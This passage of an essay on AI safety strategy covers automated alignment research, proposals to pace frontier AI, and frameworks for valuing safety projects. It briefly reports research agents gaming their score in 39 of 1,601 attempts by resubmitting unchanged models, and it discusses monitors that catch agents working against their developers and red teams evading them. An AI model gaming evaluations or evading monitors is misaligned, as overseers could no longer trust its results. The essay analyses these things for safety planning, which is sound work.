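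Rozendal and colleagues were reluctant to act as if timelines were short. They thought that raising the alarm without nuance, or building a research field in a hurry, could do lasting damage if there turned out to be plenty of time. They also noted that slow projects can be worth funding even if they might finish too late. If there's a 60% chance that advanced AI arrives before a ten-year project produces results, the project has to be 2.5 times as valuable as one that produces results immediately. Anyone who takes Ord's uncertainty seriously should expect a few slow projects to be that valuable.

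### Automated safety research

The value of the time left also depends on how much work people and machines can do in it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do some of the technical work. Two of the three worked at or with Anthropic, whose model Claude Opus 4.8 powered the agents.

They chose ten faults that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, invented facts, and flattering agreement with the user. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel to reduce it in a small open model. The agents first surveyed the literature. Each agent then proposed a training method, wrote a short paper explaining it, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and received a score. The agents could read one another's results before trying again, and continued for up to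 48 hours.

The score combined three to five tests of the same fault, and a method scored zero unless it improved results on every test. A separate AI monitor rejected methods that used the test data or copied a stronger model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, and kept one further test hidden from the agents.

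For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also did better than the untrained model on the hidden test. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and in most cases to longer conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the fault. When the agents could work towards only a single test, their improvements didn't generalise.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. If all five agents worked throughout, overtaking the humans cost an average of roughly $130 per fault, not counting the chips.

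Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The humans had up to eight hours to write down one idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Some of the agents' advantage is luck, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually a little too high. A fairer test would have let the humans run experiments too. A more striking result is that starting from a human idea made no difference to how well the agents did.

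In a smaller trial, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This setup is closer to what developers would need, since they will want today's models to help align stronger ones. But the score measured only the same ten faults, and nobody checked whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

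Chen and colleagues acknowledge limits to what the agents can do. An agent has nothing to work towards if nobody has built a test for a fault, perhaps because the fault is new or was too rare in weaker models to notice. Other faults may appear only when a system works for days on end, so each experiment would take much longer. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating, but these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

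### What is left for people to do

Automation makes some human technical work less valuable and some much more valuable. Suppose fixing a fault takes 100 hours of human work, with 60 spent proposing and testing methods and 40 spent defining the fault, building the tests and checking the result. If agents take over the 60 hours, the same human effort fixes two and a half times as many faults. An extra hour of the remaining work is then worth two and a half times as much as before, while an extra hour of thinking up methods is worth almost nothing.

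One of Ord's reasons for postponing a job was that later tools would make it easier. If agents will soon be able to tune a known training method for $4 an hour, a researcher would probably do better to spend 2026 looking for faults that nobody can yet measure than tuning the method by hand. Wei Dai's advice to work on overlooked problems leads to a similar choice, though his concern is early release, not cost.

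Automation could still leave less time for safety overall, because the same agents can also make AI more capable. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. A company can quickly see whether a model writes better programs, but it may need long trials to learn whether the model would act against its operators.

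Strategic analysis looks much harder to automate. Chen and colleagues' agents improved because they got a score after every attempt, but strategists rarely get such feedback. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Aleksandr Bowkis and others that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks like this, because people's judgement is too unreliable to catch the mistakes. An AI adviser could also have been trained, deliberately or not, to favour the company that built it.

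Parts of the job are easier to hand over to AI. An AI system can search the literature, check the algebra in a model of an arms race, or rerun the model with thousands of different assumptions. Chen and colleagues suggest training a forecaster to predict the faults of each new generation of models from what people knew about earlier ones. Strategists could test an AI adviser in a similar way, by giving it only the information available before some past decision. But few past decisions resemble the ones ahead, and the adviser's training data may include their outcomes.

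If AI agents take over much of technical research before they can do strategy, human strategic analysis becomes more valuable because it could redirect the work of thousands of automated researchers at a company. Someone has to decide which faults those researchers should work on and how much evidence is enough before a release.

### Buying time

People can also try to gain more time, which is a strategic measure whose value depends on the technical work researchers do in that time. Amodei wrote that when people called for a pause in 2023, the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?" He thought the models of that period were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones, and compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. By 2026 he considered the models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and believed that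 an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's company benefited because nobody paused in 2023, so he had a motive to look back on the proposed pause as pointless. But his argument also follows from researchers' limited ability to foresee the problems of future systems. A year of alignment research is worth more when researchers can study systems that resemble the dangerous ones, so a delay is most useful shortly before those systems arrive.

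A delay takes time to arrange. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that the signers say the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and ask the American government to support an international effort to develop them. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, points out that they aren't asking anyone to slow down yet. Developing these tools is the kind of work Ord would start early, even though its benefit comes late.

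To compare buying time with technical work, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30%. A funder can support one technical team, which would cut the risk by 0.3 percentage points, or a campaign for a year's delay. During that extra year, the whole field would cut the risk by 6 points. If the campaign has a chance *p* of winning a delay that would not otherwise happen, its expected benefit is 6*p* points. It beats the team if

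6*p* > 0.3,

which means a chance above 5%.

The delay might itself add risk. If it adds 3 points, the net benefit of the year is only 3 points, and the campaign needs a chance of success above 10%. The field might also use the time less well than the funder hoped.

| Cut in risk during the extra year | Chance needed if the delay costs nothing | Chance needed if it costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 5% | 10% |
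| 4 points | 7.5% | 30% |
| 3 points | 10% | No chance is high enough |

Twenty such teams would cut the risk by 6 points if each contributed 0.3 points. If half of them gave up research to campaign, the extra year would cut the risk by only 3 points, and if the delay itself added 3 points of risk, there would be no net benefit. So the next dollar can do more good if it goes to the campaign rather than to one more team, even if the campaign would be worthless without the existing teams.

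Automation changes the comparison less than one might expect. If it doubled what every team achieved, the extra year would be worth 12 points and the single team 0.6, so the campaign would still need a 5% chance of success if the delay had no downside. If the delay had a downside of 3 points, the doubling would lower the chance needed from 10% to about 7%.

The 3-point loss could come from harm done by existing systems during the delay, or from a less careful country taking the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, is fairly reassuring about the danger of losing the lead. It estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from American companies. If those companies slowed down, China would have less to copy. ChinaTalk therefore expects that the United States would lose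 part of its lead, but probably not all of it, if American companies' computing power were limited.

### How much time the proposals would buy

Larsen and Dean's proposal is the most specific. Each company would record what it uses its computing power for, and an independent auditor would check the figures. From January 2027, companies would use no more than 15% of that power to make AI more capable, compared with 64% in their example of a company today. They estimate that this would gain about a year, but think a year would probably not be enough to prevent AI systems from taking over. They want governments to use that time to put a more durable policy in place, so the year's value would depend on strategic work as well as technical work.

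The limit would also affect which safety research gets done. Larsen and Dean count any work that makes AI more capable toward it, even if the work also makes AI safer. An alignment method that also made AI much more capable would therefore have to compete with ordinary capability research for the 15%, so companies would have a reason to prefer safety projects that don't make AI more capable.

Amodei's September essay was less specific about quantities. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree, with their governments' help, on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. He also wanted those governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states. Elon Musk supported him but added, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could only hold new capabilities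 back from the public. Holding back a release gives the public more time to prepare but does much less about dangers inside a company, where the attack on Hugging Face began.

At the end of November, Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. Anthropic was using the time to protect its models against theft and improve their alignment. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. At the rate in the example, a six-week stop across the whole industry would have been worth about 0.7 points, more than twice as much as the technical team. A delay at one company is worth less because its rivals carry on.

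Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new leading model for research on making its successor more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days. If a company finished such a model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 12%, and the proposed law by at most 50–75%. The real effect would be smaller because staff could keep working with older models. Anthropic presents the 14-day wait as an experiment and a first step, which fits its small effect.

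Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work during the 14 days. The company had just sold shares to the public, and its products kept coming out on schedule. But Tech Trenches accepts that there was probably some delay, because Anthropic had mentioned one in its October filing for the share sale, where a false statement could have had legal consequences.

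An auditor with access to Larsen and Dean's records could settle much of this dispute. But someone would first have to build software that logs every job on a company's chips and separates capability research from other work, a distinction Larsen and Dean admit is hard to define. Without a solution, companies that agreed to slow down would have little way of knowing whether the others had.

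## How can one judge whether a project makes a safe outcome more likely?

An auditor could tell a funder whether AI companies had slowed down, but not whether the next million dollars would do more good if it paid for audits or for alignment research. To choose, the funder has to put both benefits on one scale. The quantity to estimate is

(chance of a safe outcome with the project − chance without it) / cost.

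Projects can be ranked by how much they achieve per dollar or per person, and the choice can change the ranking. Suppose a technical project adds 0.04 percentage points to the chance of a safe outcome, using $4 million and a year's work by five people, while a campaign adds 0.03 points using $1 million and a year's work by ten. The campaign is three times as good per dollar, but the technical project is nearly three times as good per person. A funder should divide the gain by whichever resource is harder to get more of.

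Because the differences are small, people estimate them in small units. A basis point is 0.01 percentage points, and a microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, so a basis point is 100 microdooms. The period an estimate covers also matters. *Thresholds 1*, which asks how much donors should pay to reduce such risks, points out that cutting the total risk over all future time by one basis point achieves much more than cutting this century's risk by one. If humanity would have only a 50% chance of surviving later centuries after getting through this one, cutting this century's risk by one basis point cuts the total risk by half a basis point.

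### Bostrom's rule and the value of safe futures

Bostrom proposed that people who want to do good for the world as a whole should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He named this rule maxipok. For someone working on AI, it means choosing projects by how much they raise the chance of a safe outcome.

Maxipok treats all safe futures as equally good. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives an imaginary case in which this leads to the wrong choice. Terrorists have bioweapons that could kill everyone, and a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. But it would also make authoritarian control permanent, reducing the value of the future by 5% at every later time. Maxipok would still recommend the world government.

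To see why that is a mistake, let *P* be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and *K* the average value of the future if people do avoid it. The subscript *b* stands for the baseline without the action, and *x* for the world with it. The total change in expected value is

(*P*ₓ − *P*_b) × *K*_b + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*_b).

A project's effect on the expected value of the future combines the gain from making catastrophe less likely with the change in how good the safe futures are. Suppose a world government would raise the chance of a safe outcome from 99% to 100% but lower the value of a safe future from 100 to 95. If catastrophe is worth 0, the net effect is 0.01 × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = −4. Much smaller losses can also outweigh a gain in safety. If the chance of a safe outcome is 80% and a project raises it by 0.1 percentage points, a fall of about 0.12% in the value of safe futures would cancel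 the benefit.

Bostrom's rule would be a good guide if almost every possible future were either nearly worthless or close to the best possible. That might be the case if any society decent enough to survive would eventually work out how to live well. Forethought answers that an immortal dictator might learn what was right and not care. Different groups might also divide up the resources of space, so that the future achieved 30% or 60% of its potential, depending on how much the groups with good values controlled.

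Advanced AI weakens another defence, that only a catastrophe has lasting effects. An AI system enforcing a constitution could copy itself exactly and restore an old copy if its goals began to drift, so the constitution might last as long as civilisation. Forethought thinks people are at least as likely to lock in some such arrangement this century as to go extinct.

Readers of *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the argument, raised some good objections. One pointed out that Bostrom had called maxipok a rule of thumb at best. A single failure doesn't refute a rule of thumb, and critics need to show that people would do better with a different rule. The same reader suggested that most arrangements that could permanently keep us from the best futures would leave us with less than 10% of their value. Those would count as existential catastrophes, so following maxipok would already mean avoiding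 them. Another reader thought that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent.

The last reply is a strong reason to keep the chance of a safe outcome as the main measure. But the objection applies more to some projects than to others. A better way to detect deception in AI systems probably won't decide who governs the world in 200 years, but an international agency that controls all advanced computing might. A funder can therefore rank projects by how much they raise the chance of a safe outcome, then look separately at any that would make an institution permanent. Forethought's suggestion that governments should have to renew major treaties periodically would help, because such treaties can reduce the risk without binding everyone forever.

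### Nine questions about a project

Nobody can directly estimate a difference of 0.04 percentage points, but people can break the estimate into questions they can argue about. Suppose one team is building a monitor that spots AI agents working against their developer's instructions, and another is designing an agreement for the American and Chinese governments to limit the largest training runs and inspect each other's data centres.

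| Question | The monitor | The agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What failure does it address? | An agent works against its developer and nobody notices | Developers race to build systems that nobody knows how to align |
| How likely is it to succeed? | It has to catch agents that try to hide | Inspectors have to verify the limit without learning commercial secrets |
| Who must adopt it, and will they? | A few AI companies, which may agree if it's cheap | Two rival governments, which probably won't |
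| How large is the effect? | Moderate, because some agents will get past it | Large, because it binds every big developer in both countries |
| What would happen without it? | Companies would probably build something similar later | Few other people are working on it |
| How could it do harm? | Companies trust it and use more dangerous agents | A clumsy proposal turns officials against inspections |
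| Will it be ready in time? | Probably, since engineers can test it on today's models | Perhaps not, since negotiations take years |
| In which futures does it help? | Those where agents leave traces that a monitor can read | Those where dangerous AI still needs large data centres |
| What early evidence would show it failing? | Red teams keep getting past it | Inspectors in a trial miss a hidden data centre |

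Several of the answers go into one calculation:

benefit = chance of success × chance of adoption × size of effect × counterfactual share − expected harm.

The counterfactual share is the fraction of the effect that wouldn't have happened anyway. Timing affects the chance of success, since a project that finishes too late has failed. The failure addressed and the range of futures help determine the size of the effect, so giving them separate factors would count them twice.

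A team should be able to describe how events could lead to a catastrophe and where its project would interrupt them. The project's benefit also depends on what else could go wrong. For example, a project might remove a danger that has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the other dangers are independent of it and together have a 10% chance of causing one, the chance of a safe outcome rises from 81% to 90%. If their combined chance is 90%, it rises only from 9% to 10%.

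Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, warn against requiring every project to directly address a particular failure. Accidents in complex systems usually have many contributing causes, such as a careless safety culture, commercial pressure or safety features that cost too much. A project that makes monitoring cheaper may prevent disasters that nobody could have predicted. But almost any project can claim some indirect benefit, so a reasonable compromise is to accept such a claim if the team can say who would behave differently because of its work, and how.

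The team building the monitor should define success before it starts, for example as catching 95% of hidden sabotage with no more than one false alarm per thousand tasks. The team designing the agreement could aim for a trial in which inspectors find a data centre that its owners have tried to hide. Without such targets, both teams will be tempted to count a published report as success.

Adoption needs a separate estimate because a project can succeed technically and still change nothing. It may also depend heavily on events. Hendrycks and Mazeika quote the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote that only a crisis produces real change, and that what people do in one depends on the ideas "lying around". Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI crisis that would make governments 32% likely to adopt the inspection agreement. Without a crisis, they are only 2% likely to adopt it. The overall chance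 is

0.1 × 0.32 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.05.

Almost two thirds of that comes from the crisis, so having a usable draft ready when it happens matters most. OpenAI introduced safety cases after the attack on Hugging Face, which fits this pattern because other industries had developed the practice long before.

Critch argues that research can also make adoption more likely by making it harder for companies to resist a rule on the grounds that nobody knows how to comply with it. That objection is harder to make when a solution is one year of research away instead of ten, and harder still once researchers have published one. He considers weakening this objection the most important contribution computer scientists can make to preventing existential catastrophe, as long as they don't exaggerate how complete their solutions are. The engineers building the monitor might therefore do most of their good by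 making it possible for a law to require monitoring.

One consideration is the size of the project's effect on the chance of catastrophe, which may be small even if the project makes a large improvement in a laboratory. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines", where 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Each extra nine makes failure ten times less likely. But AI systems will perform some operations a very large number of times. Critch calculates that each of a million operations must be about 99.99994% safe for us to be just 55% sure that none of them causes a catastrophe.

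| Safety of one operation | Nines | Chance that a million independent operations are all safe |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 4 | Practically zero |
| 99.999% | 5 | 0.005% |
| 99.9999% | 6 | 37% |
| 99.99999% | 7 | 90% |
| 99.999999% | 8 | 99% |

Moving from four nines to five is a tenfold improvement but barely changes the result, while moving from six to seven raises the chance of safety by 53 percentage points. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that extra nines don't have steeply diminishing returns, because each one makes civilisation last ten times longer on average. That follows if the danger continues indefinitely. If it lasts for a limited period, most of the benefit comes from a narrow range of nines, and work on earlier ones is useful mainly as a step towards that range. The same is true of the agreement if one secret project is enough to cause a catastrophe. Finding half of all hidden data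 centres may then make the world little safer than finding none.

**The counterfactual effect.** If someone else would have built a monitor anyway, the monitor's team deserves credit only for building it sooner, as with Christiano's work on human feedback. A project also takes people away from other work. If its engineers would otherwise have done research that raised the chance of a safe outcome by 0.01 percentage points, the funder should subtract that too. Likewise, experienced diplomats who join the agreement team might have been useful inside a government.

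**Harm.** Risk compensation and capability spillover can reduce or reverse the benefit of a technical project, and the unilateralist's curse is a particular danger for teams that approach governments on their own. Some of this harm occurs even if the project fails, so it's a mistake to multiply every harm by the chance of success, as we do with the benefit. A clumsy proposal can put officials off inspections for years, even if nobody completes a good draft. The monitor, by contrast, is most likely to do harm if companies adopt it.

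Hendrycks and Mazeika favour building safety into AI systems early. They cite a report for the US Department of Defense estimating that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development, and they think the internet is still insecure because the designers of its first protocols didn't plan for attackers. Ord's point about nearsightedness counts against this advice when the work depends on one type of AI system.

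Projects that help in many futures are attractive, but a funder should weight those futures by their probability, not just count them. Suppose a monitor would cut the risk by 1 percentage point in several futures with a combined probability of 80%, while an agreement would cut it by 5 points in a single future with a probability of 20%. The monitor would reduce the risk by 0.8 points on average and the agreement by 1 point, so the agreement is better even though it has an 80% chance of being useless.

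**Early evidence.** Before a project starts, its team and its funder should agree on a date and a result that would make them stop. Suppose the monitor has a 30% chance of working. If 80% of monitors that work would pass a six-month trial, and only 20% of those that don't, then passing raises the chance to 63% and failing lowers it to 10%, which is enough of a difference to decide whether to continue.

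We usually learn less from trials of strategic projects. Officials are often polite, so a friendly meeting might follow 60% of good proposals and 40% of bad ones. If we again start with a 30% chance that the proposal is good, a friendly meeting raises that chance only to 39%, and an unfriendly one lowers it to 22%. A better test would be to ask officials for something that takes effort, such as assigning staff to a trial inspection.

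### What the existing tools leave out

Several simpler tools cover parts of this checklist. Funders often rank problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Hendrycks and Mazeika define importance as how much risk substantial progress on a problem would remove, tractability as how much progress extra resources would probably bring, and neglectedness as how little people have explored the problem. They suggest, for instance, that a problem is more likely to be neglected if it falls outside most researchers' skills or doesn't seem respectable.

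Rating problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability is a quick way to find promising areas, but a good project and a foolish one get the same ratings if they address the same problem. The ratings also leave out whether anyone will use the work and whether it could do harm. A researcher could make excellent progress on an important, neglected problem with a method that no company will use, or with one that hastens a dangerous release.

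Elsewhere in their guide, Hendrycks and Mazeika address some of these gaps by asking researchers to report a method's effect on general ability alongside its safety score. This would help expose misleading scores like those described in *Safetywashing*. Some methods of anomaly detection (noticing when a system meets something unfamiliar or behaves strangely) do well on this test because they improve safety without making the system more accurate.

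The test is useful for detecting capability spillover, but it doesn't help a funder estimate how much a better safety score would lower the risk, and it can't be applied to a treaty. On adoption, Hendrycks and Mazeika mainly advise researchers to make safety features cheaper. They also count rules, social pressure and the judgement of leaders as causes of safety, but they offer no comparable way to measure them.

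In 2020, Critch rated ten areas of AI research on their helpfulness, educational value and neglect. Helpfulness is how much contributions to an area would help prevent existential catastrophe, given how everyone is likely to use them, including people with other aims. Educational value is how much a researcher who cares about existential risk would learn by working in the area. Neglect is how far technical progress in the area falls short of what Critch thinks is necessary.

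| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect expected in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness in unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Theory of how agents make decisions | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Understanding how models work inside | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Combining many people's preferences | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Holding developers and systems to account | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

All the scores are out of ten. The best feature of this tool is that it separates helpfulness from educational value, so a student can choose a subject for what it teaches even if it isn't very useful in itself. Critch gave decision theory an 8 for educational value because it helps people question assumptions about safety more than the other subjects do. He gave it only a 3 for helpfulness because a better understanding of human decisions could, for example, help advertisers manipulate people. The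 forecasts of neglect also give a rough idea of how much difference one more researcher would make. Someone who started a long project on the inner workings of models in 2020 could expect many others to have joined them by 2030.

Critch called the scores "entirely subjective" and assigned them with almost no deference to other researchers. He scored only areas of technical research, not lobbying or diplomacy. The scores also don't show whether an 8 is twice or a hundred times as valuable as a 4.

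The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, estimated the value of programmes that bring people into technical safety research, measuring it in quality-adjusted research years. One quality-adjusted year equals a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning, on a topic as relevant as making models resist attack. Work counts for more if the researcher is better or the topic is more relevant, and for less if it is done later or the researcher may leave the field.

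Using its model, the Center attributed about 150 research years to a $5,200 social event at a machine-learning conference and 43 to a $9 million fellowship for young people. By these estimates, the event was about 6,000 times as productive per dollar. The Center warned that the figures were a starting point for discussion and that the fellowship also had aims that the model didn't include.

Much depends on whether one assumes that research loses or gains value the later it is done. The Center valued research 20% less for each year's delay, so six research years in eight years' time were worth one today. Someone who thought research would become 20% more valuable each year, because the models would be more relevant, would consider 0.23 of a research year in eight years' time equal to one today. That person would value a student who will finish a doctorate in eight years about 26 times as highly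 as the Center would.

Research years, though, measure labour rather than its effect on safety. A year spent on a method that every company adopts counts the same as a year spent on one that nobody reads about, if the researchers and topics are equally good. The Center acknowledged that its unit gives no value to work by politicians, lobbyists or military leaders. The unit is reasonable for comparing a workshop with a student course, but using it to compare technical and social work would determine the answer regardless of the evidence.

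### A worked comparison

The checklist lets us compare the monitor with the agreement directly. All the numbers below are invented, and the two projects cost the same.

| | The monitor | The agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Chance of adoption if it succeeds | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Cut in risk if adopted | 2 points | 5 points |
| Counterfactual share | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| **Expected benefit** | 0.06 points | 0.06 points |
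| Expected harm | 0.02 points | 0.03 points |
| **Net benefit** | **0.04 points** | **0.03 points** |

The two projects have equal expected benefits. The agreement would achieve much more than the monitor if governments adopted it, but they almost certainly won't. The monitor is the better project only because its expected harm is slightly lower.

If the chance that companies adopt the monitor is 0.15 instead of 0.3, the monitor's expected benefit halves to 0.03 points. If the harm stays the same, its net benefit falls to 0.01 points, a third of the agreement's. If the monitor does harm only when companies adopt it, the harm halves too, and the net benefit is 0.02 points, which is still less than the agreement's.

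The ranking changes if the monitor's chance of adoption falls below 0.25. It also changes if the agreement's chance of adoption rises from 0.05 to 0.06, which would bring its net benefit to 0.042 points. I doubt that anyone can tell whether the chance of two governments signing an agreement is 5% or 6%. The calculation does help by showing that the funder should spend the next week asking companies whether they would use the monitor and asking officials what would make them consider inspections. That would be more useful than refining the estimate of how well the monitor works, if everyone already agrees on that estimate.

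### False precision

An answer such as 0.04 points looks more exact than it is. If each of the four factors for the monitor could be wrong by a factor of 1.5, its expected benefit could be as low as 0.012 points or as high as 0.30. After subtracting the harm, the net effect ranges from slightly harmful to seven times the original estimate. The errors probably won't all point the same way. If they are independent, a typical combined error is a factor of about 2.25, which gives a net benefit between 0.007 and 0.115 points.

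Published estimates have the same weakness. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* calculates that one more person who makes a career in the field averts 49 microdooms. The calculation starts with 350 people in the field and supposes that 100,000 would be ideal and could cut the risk by 20 percentage points. Each new person adds less than the last, following a logarithm:

20 points × ln(351/350) / ln(100,000) ≈ 0.005 points.

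Starting with 3,500 people instead would divide the answer by ten, while doubling the ideal number would hardly change it. The answer is also proportional to the 20 points, which nobody has measured. The post describes its models as "extremely naive and simple", and this one doesn't distinguish between engineers and lobbyists.

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety* compares an early-career researcher's work with donations to effective charities. Its author used an AI model to find sources and later couldn't say where one input, 0.75%, had come from. The author also thought other numbers were probably wrong, and now endorses the calculation only as an illustration of what a set of sceptical assumptions implies. Readers couldn't learn any of this from the final figure alone.

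Choosing the top proposal out of 50 makes the problem worse, because its estimate is probably too high, like the best scores of Chen and colleagues' agents. To correct for this, the funder should move each estimate towards the average for similar projects, and move less reliable estimates a larger share of the way. Suppose the average project is worth 0.01 points. If errors in estimating technical projects are as large as the real differences between them, their estimates should move halfway to the average, so the monitor's 0.04 becomes 0.025. If estimates of strategic projects are less reliable and should move three quarters of the way, the agreement's 0.03 becomes 0.015.

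This correction can easily turn into a bias against anything that is hard to measure. An unreliable estimate is a reason to rely more on the average, but the average for strategic projects may be high. If it were 0.03 points, the agreement's estimate wouldn't fall. Someone who gives strategic work no credit because its results are uncertain has assumed that the average is zero. The bias can arise from Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice that a problem is more likely to be tractable if researchers have a benchmark for it and are making progress. This advice is sensible for choosing between technical problems, but a funder who used it to choose between engineering and diplomacy would favour engineering every time.

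Multiplication is biased toward projects with a single clear route to success. It leaves out the benefit of training people, which Dafoe stresses. A funder can add an estimate of this benefit, provided they do the same for technical projects.

### When to fund both

If a funder cares only about the chance of a safe outcome, and every dollar spent on a project does as much good as the last, the funder should give all the money to the project with the highest estimated benefit per dollar. Dividing the money would lower the expected benefit, so uncertainty about which project is best isn't in itself a reason to fund more than one.

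Later grants in the same area usually achieve less than earlier ones. Suppose the funder can afford two projects. A first monitoring team is worth 0.04 points, and a second is worth 0.025 because it would repeat some of the first team's work. The agreement is worth 0.03. Two monitoring teams would add 0.065 points, while one team and the agreement would add 0.07. So the funder should support one of each, even though the first monitoring team is worth more than the agreement.

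The projects may also help each other. If a working monitor made inspections more credible and raised the agreement's chance of adoption from 5% to 7%, that would add another 0.024 points. The monitor has a 20% chance of working, so on average this adds about 0.005 points to the value of funding both.

Funders can also learn from small grants where to spend larger sums. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* lists this kind of learning among its reasons for making a grant. Its example is Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety. The fund's team paid for his work when other funders were sceptical of reaching the public through videos, partly to find out whether doing so could do any good. The team now regards the grant as one of its better ones and says the videos have given hundreds of thousands of new people accurate information about AI risk. This evidence of the audience's size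 was enough to justify continuing, although reaching people is only the first step towards changing what anyone does about AI.

A small donor usually doesn't need a mixed portfolio, because the mix across the whole field is what matters. If other funders already support many monitoring teams and nobody supports work on inspections, the donor can give everything to inspections. A large funder has more reason to spread its grants, because they may use up the best opportunities in an area, and researchers may move into whatever it supports.

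## How have researchers and funders divided their effort, and why?

In 2014, technical and strategic work on AI risk received roughly equal, small amounts of money. The Future of Humanity Institute mostly studied strategy, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) mostly did technical research, and together they spent $1.75 million. These figures come from AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), in which Sebastian Farquhar of the Centre for Effective Altruism added up the budgets of organisations that explicitly aimed to reduce existential risk from superintelligence.

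Total spending rose to $3.28 million in 2015 and doubled to $6.56 million in 2016, when more than 50 organisations had programmes of this kind. Strategy budgets grew by only about 20% in 2016, so strategy's share of the total fell to about 60% of what it had been in 2015.

Farquhar warned that spending figures exaggerate the growth of technical safety work. Several leading researchers had moved from non-profits to Google DeepMind and OpenAI, where he assumed that each cost about $300,000 a year. A move like this could raise the recorded spending on a researcher about tenfold, even if their research stayed the same. Very few people did technical safety work at the end of 2016. MIRI had the largest group, with seven research fellows, and DeepMind probably had the second largest, with three or four.

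Farquhar thought strategy had lagged because its talent "pipeline" was harder to specify and improve. A student who wanted to do machine-learning research could take a doctorate in it, but a future AI strategist had no obvious course to take, so he suggested creating one. Organisations also avoided public outreach for fear of framing the subject badly. Neither explanation implies that strategic work was less valuable. He worried that its slow growth would leave policymakers without good advice and safety researchers out of touch with the rest of the AI community.

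Cotton-Barratt's colleague Max Dalton tried to compare the two kinds of research directly, using a mathematical model of how extra money and people turn into progress on a safety problem. He used it to study, among other questions, how much an investment in strategy research would reduce existential risk compared with the same investment in technical research. The Future of Life Institute described the model in its interview with Cotton-Barratt.

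Technical projects fitted the model better because they give clearer feedback. Someone who improves a reinforcement-learning method can soon test whether it makes a system behave more safely, whereas it's hard to quantify what more research into the ethics of AI would achieve. But the test can't show whether companies will adopt the method or whether it would prevent a catastrophe, and those outcomes are as hard to model for a technical project as for a strategic one.

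### People and money since 2022

The staffing gap between technical and non-technical work has narrowed. Staff estimates for 115 organisations in September 2025 suggest that about 600 people worked full time on technical safety and 500 on non-technical work, compared with roughly 300 and 100 in 2022.

The ratio depends heavily on which work counts as technical. The technical total, more exactly 620, includes 100 people at METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, whose main work is evaluating models. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) defines the field more narrowly, as technical work intended to keep future AI systems from having large unintended effects, and leaves out policy, strategy, misuse and general tests of capability. If all 100 evaluators counted as non-technical, the non-technical group would be larger, by 589 to 520.

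The non-technical total of 489 is also generous, since it includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where one staff member thought perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant to advanced AI. Only about 80 of the 489 worked for organisations that mainly do advocacy, such as PauseAI and ControlAI. The technical estimates miss many academics and Chinese research groups.

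Money is harder to divide between the two fields. The largest philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has published two totals. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a combined figure for technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (training people and founding organisations). The *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives a figure for technical safety alone.

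| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Technical safety alone | $46 million | $157 million | – |

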